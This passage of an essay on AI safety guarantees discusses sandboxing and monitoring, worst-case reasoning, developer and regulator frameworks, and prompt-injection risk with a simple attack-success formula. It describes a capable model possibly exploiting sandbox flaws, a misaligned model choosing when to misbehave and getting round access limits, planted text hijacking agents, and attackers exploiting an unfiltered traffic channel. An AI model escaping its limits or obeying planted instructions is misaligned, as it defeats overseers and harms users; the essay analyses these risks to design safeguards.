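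Restrictions on access are also only as good as the software that enforces them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models in sandboxes during research and monitoring them closely once staff start to use them. Yet according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Sandboxes are well-protected systems too, so they may have flaws that such a model could exploit. A spending limit at an outside bank is probably harder to bypass than one in software that the model can inspect. Monitoring also requires more computation, about 20% more for OpenAI's new monitoring according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

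A developer that can't limit the damage from a model can still withhold it. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models. It does less about misalignment if staff keep using them, since Anthropic judges in its own risk report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely in internal use than in external use.

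### The dispute over worst-case thinking

People who assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong do so for several distinct reasons. One is that somebody is trying to make the system fail.

Nobody sets out to produce a misaligned model, but training will probably produce one if most of the models it could produce are misaligned. The proportion of safe models therefore matters a great deal. If half of the possible models were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one, whereas a filter that blocked half of all phrasings would stop hardly any determined attackers.

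Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't think this is likely, but the assumption is simple, and a method that works under it also works in every easier situation. Other people worry about how many things could go wrong. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Projects also tend to go worse than their planners expect.

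If the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped curve as safety work accumulates, extra work makes the most difference when that chance is near one half. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks disaster is likely should concentrate on worlds that are better than expected, so this isn't an argument for pessimism in general.

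Each of these reasons calls for a different answer to a critic who says a scenario is far-fetched. A cryptographer can agree that it is. Someone worried about a hundred small failures has to defend the number of failures and their probabilities. Someone facing an attacker can answer that the attacker will look for far-fetched scenarios because nobody has prepared for them.

Critics complain that worst-case standards make problems either hopeless or trivial. Both complaints are correct if the standard is being right in every possible world. The problem is then hopeless because, for any method of learning from data, one can construct a world in which its predictions are wrong. It is also trivial because a crude method may count as optimal if no other has a better worst case. Both complaints arise because finding the method with the best worst case can be easy even when that worst case is unacceptable.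 Making the worst case acceptable is at least as hard as making the average acceptable, since the highest failure rate can't be below the average one.

One remedy is to seek a weaker guarantee. A developer can aim for a method that does nearly as well in every possible world as the best available method would have done there. A developer can also seek a guarantee against only one kind of failure. For example, it may be possible to guarantee that a chatbot never transfers money without approval, even though guaranteeing that it is never wrong isn't feasible.

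Another remedy is to assume the worst about whatever an attacker controls and use averages for the rest. The worst case is a practical concern for a system that people have reason to attack, because attackers look for it and share what they find. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks got past defences that had looked almost perfect against ordinary attacks. Attackers choose the prompt, but they don't control the random draws in the model's reply or the number of other attackers. In the warehouse there is no opponent, so an average is enough. A misaligned model controls its own outputs, so a safeguard against it has to hold for every output, as the bank's spending limit does.

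### What regulators and developers ask for

Murray and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Test flights couldn't show this, since 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts. If three independent backup systems each fail in one hour out of a thousand, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours.

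AI developers can't yet justify multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards, because one jailbreak could defeat both a chatbot's refusal training and its filters. Murray and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, not for the resulting risk. The Frontier Model Forum explains that risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain.

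METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines one cyber threshold as the ability to solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Reaching this threshold triggers requirements such as protecting the model from theft and checking the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities. The threshold measures the model's ability, and the framework doesn't require anyone to show how likely an attack is once the safeguards are in place.

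The standards for the safeguards themselves are mostly qualitative. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch objects that what level of assurance would be enough is very unclear. Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is open to the same objection. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

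Outside review can help enforce a qualitative standard. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A reviewer can reject a poor argument without a numerical threshold, but reviewers might disagree about which arguments to reject.

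Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and apply a safety margin, which must allow for someone circumventing the safeguards. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks. The Code lists techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees only as one example of a possible safeguard.

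CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define these criteria in advance, so that they can't loosen them just before a release. They could still choose lenient criteria from the start. The Code also requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For misuse, one obvious condition is that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak.

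None of these frameworks requires an expected loss below a stated figure or a proof that covers every attack, but developers are moving towards more structured arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and limits on the pace of development. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small but never zero.

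### Mixed cases

Some risks don't fit a single type. In prompt injection, an honest user picks one part of an AI agent's input and an attacker plants the other. Let $f(u, z)$ be the chance that the agent obeys the planted text $z$ while working on the request $u$. An attacker who has to plant the text in advance can achieve at most

$$\max_z\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}[f(u,z)],$$

while one who knows the request before choosing the text can achieve

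$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\big[\max_z f(u,z)\big],$$

which is never smaller. Suppose half of the requests are for travel bookings and half are for summaries. If one text takes over the agent only during bookings and another only during summaries, an attacker who plants either of them in advance succeeds half the time. An attacker who knows the request always succeeds, and so might one who puts both texts on the same page.

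A developer could estimate the number of successful attacks by multiplying this chance by the number of planted texts that agents read. If agents read a million pages a day and one page in 100,000 contains such a text, they read ten planted texts a day, and about five attacks succeed. But that share will rise if attackers learn which pages agents visit most, because they will plant their texts there.

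A limit on the agent's permissions is more dependable. For example, the developer can require the user's approval before an agent that has read outside text sends money or private data. Like the spending limit, this works regardless of why the agent tries to send them, so it also covers honest mistakes and misaligned models. Requiring approval is inconvenient, though, and someone who has to approve fifty actions a day will soon stop reading them.

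An accident can also leave a system open to misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the risk may have been small. But testing how well a classifier resists jailbreaks would not reveal that it isn't running. If 1% of a service's traffic has no filter, the average failure rate rises by only about one percentage point, but an attacker who finds the gap faces no filter. To catch such gaps, the developer needs to check routinely that every channel has its safeguards switched on.

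| Risk | Who picks the input | Suitable guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Nobody in particular | Failure rate over a stated profile of use, with a margin for drift | Use may change, or include something the profile left out |
| Fraud and other misuse with limited harm | Many attackers, some of whom adapt | Expected loss per year | One shared jailbreak can multiply the losses |
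| Misuse that could kill many people | A few determined attackers | Minimum cost of attack for named attackers, with a response plan | Attackers may be better equipped than the testers, and there are few past cases to check against |
| Misalignment | The model, by choosing when to misbehave | Limits on access and damage | A capable model may get round the limits, and some harms have no upper limit |
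| Instructions planted in data | The user and an attacker | Approval for risky actions after reading outside text | Users may approve without reading |
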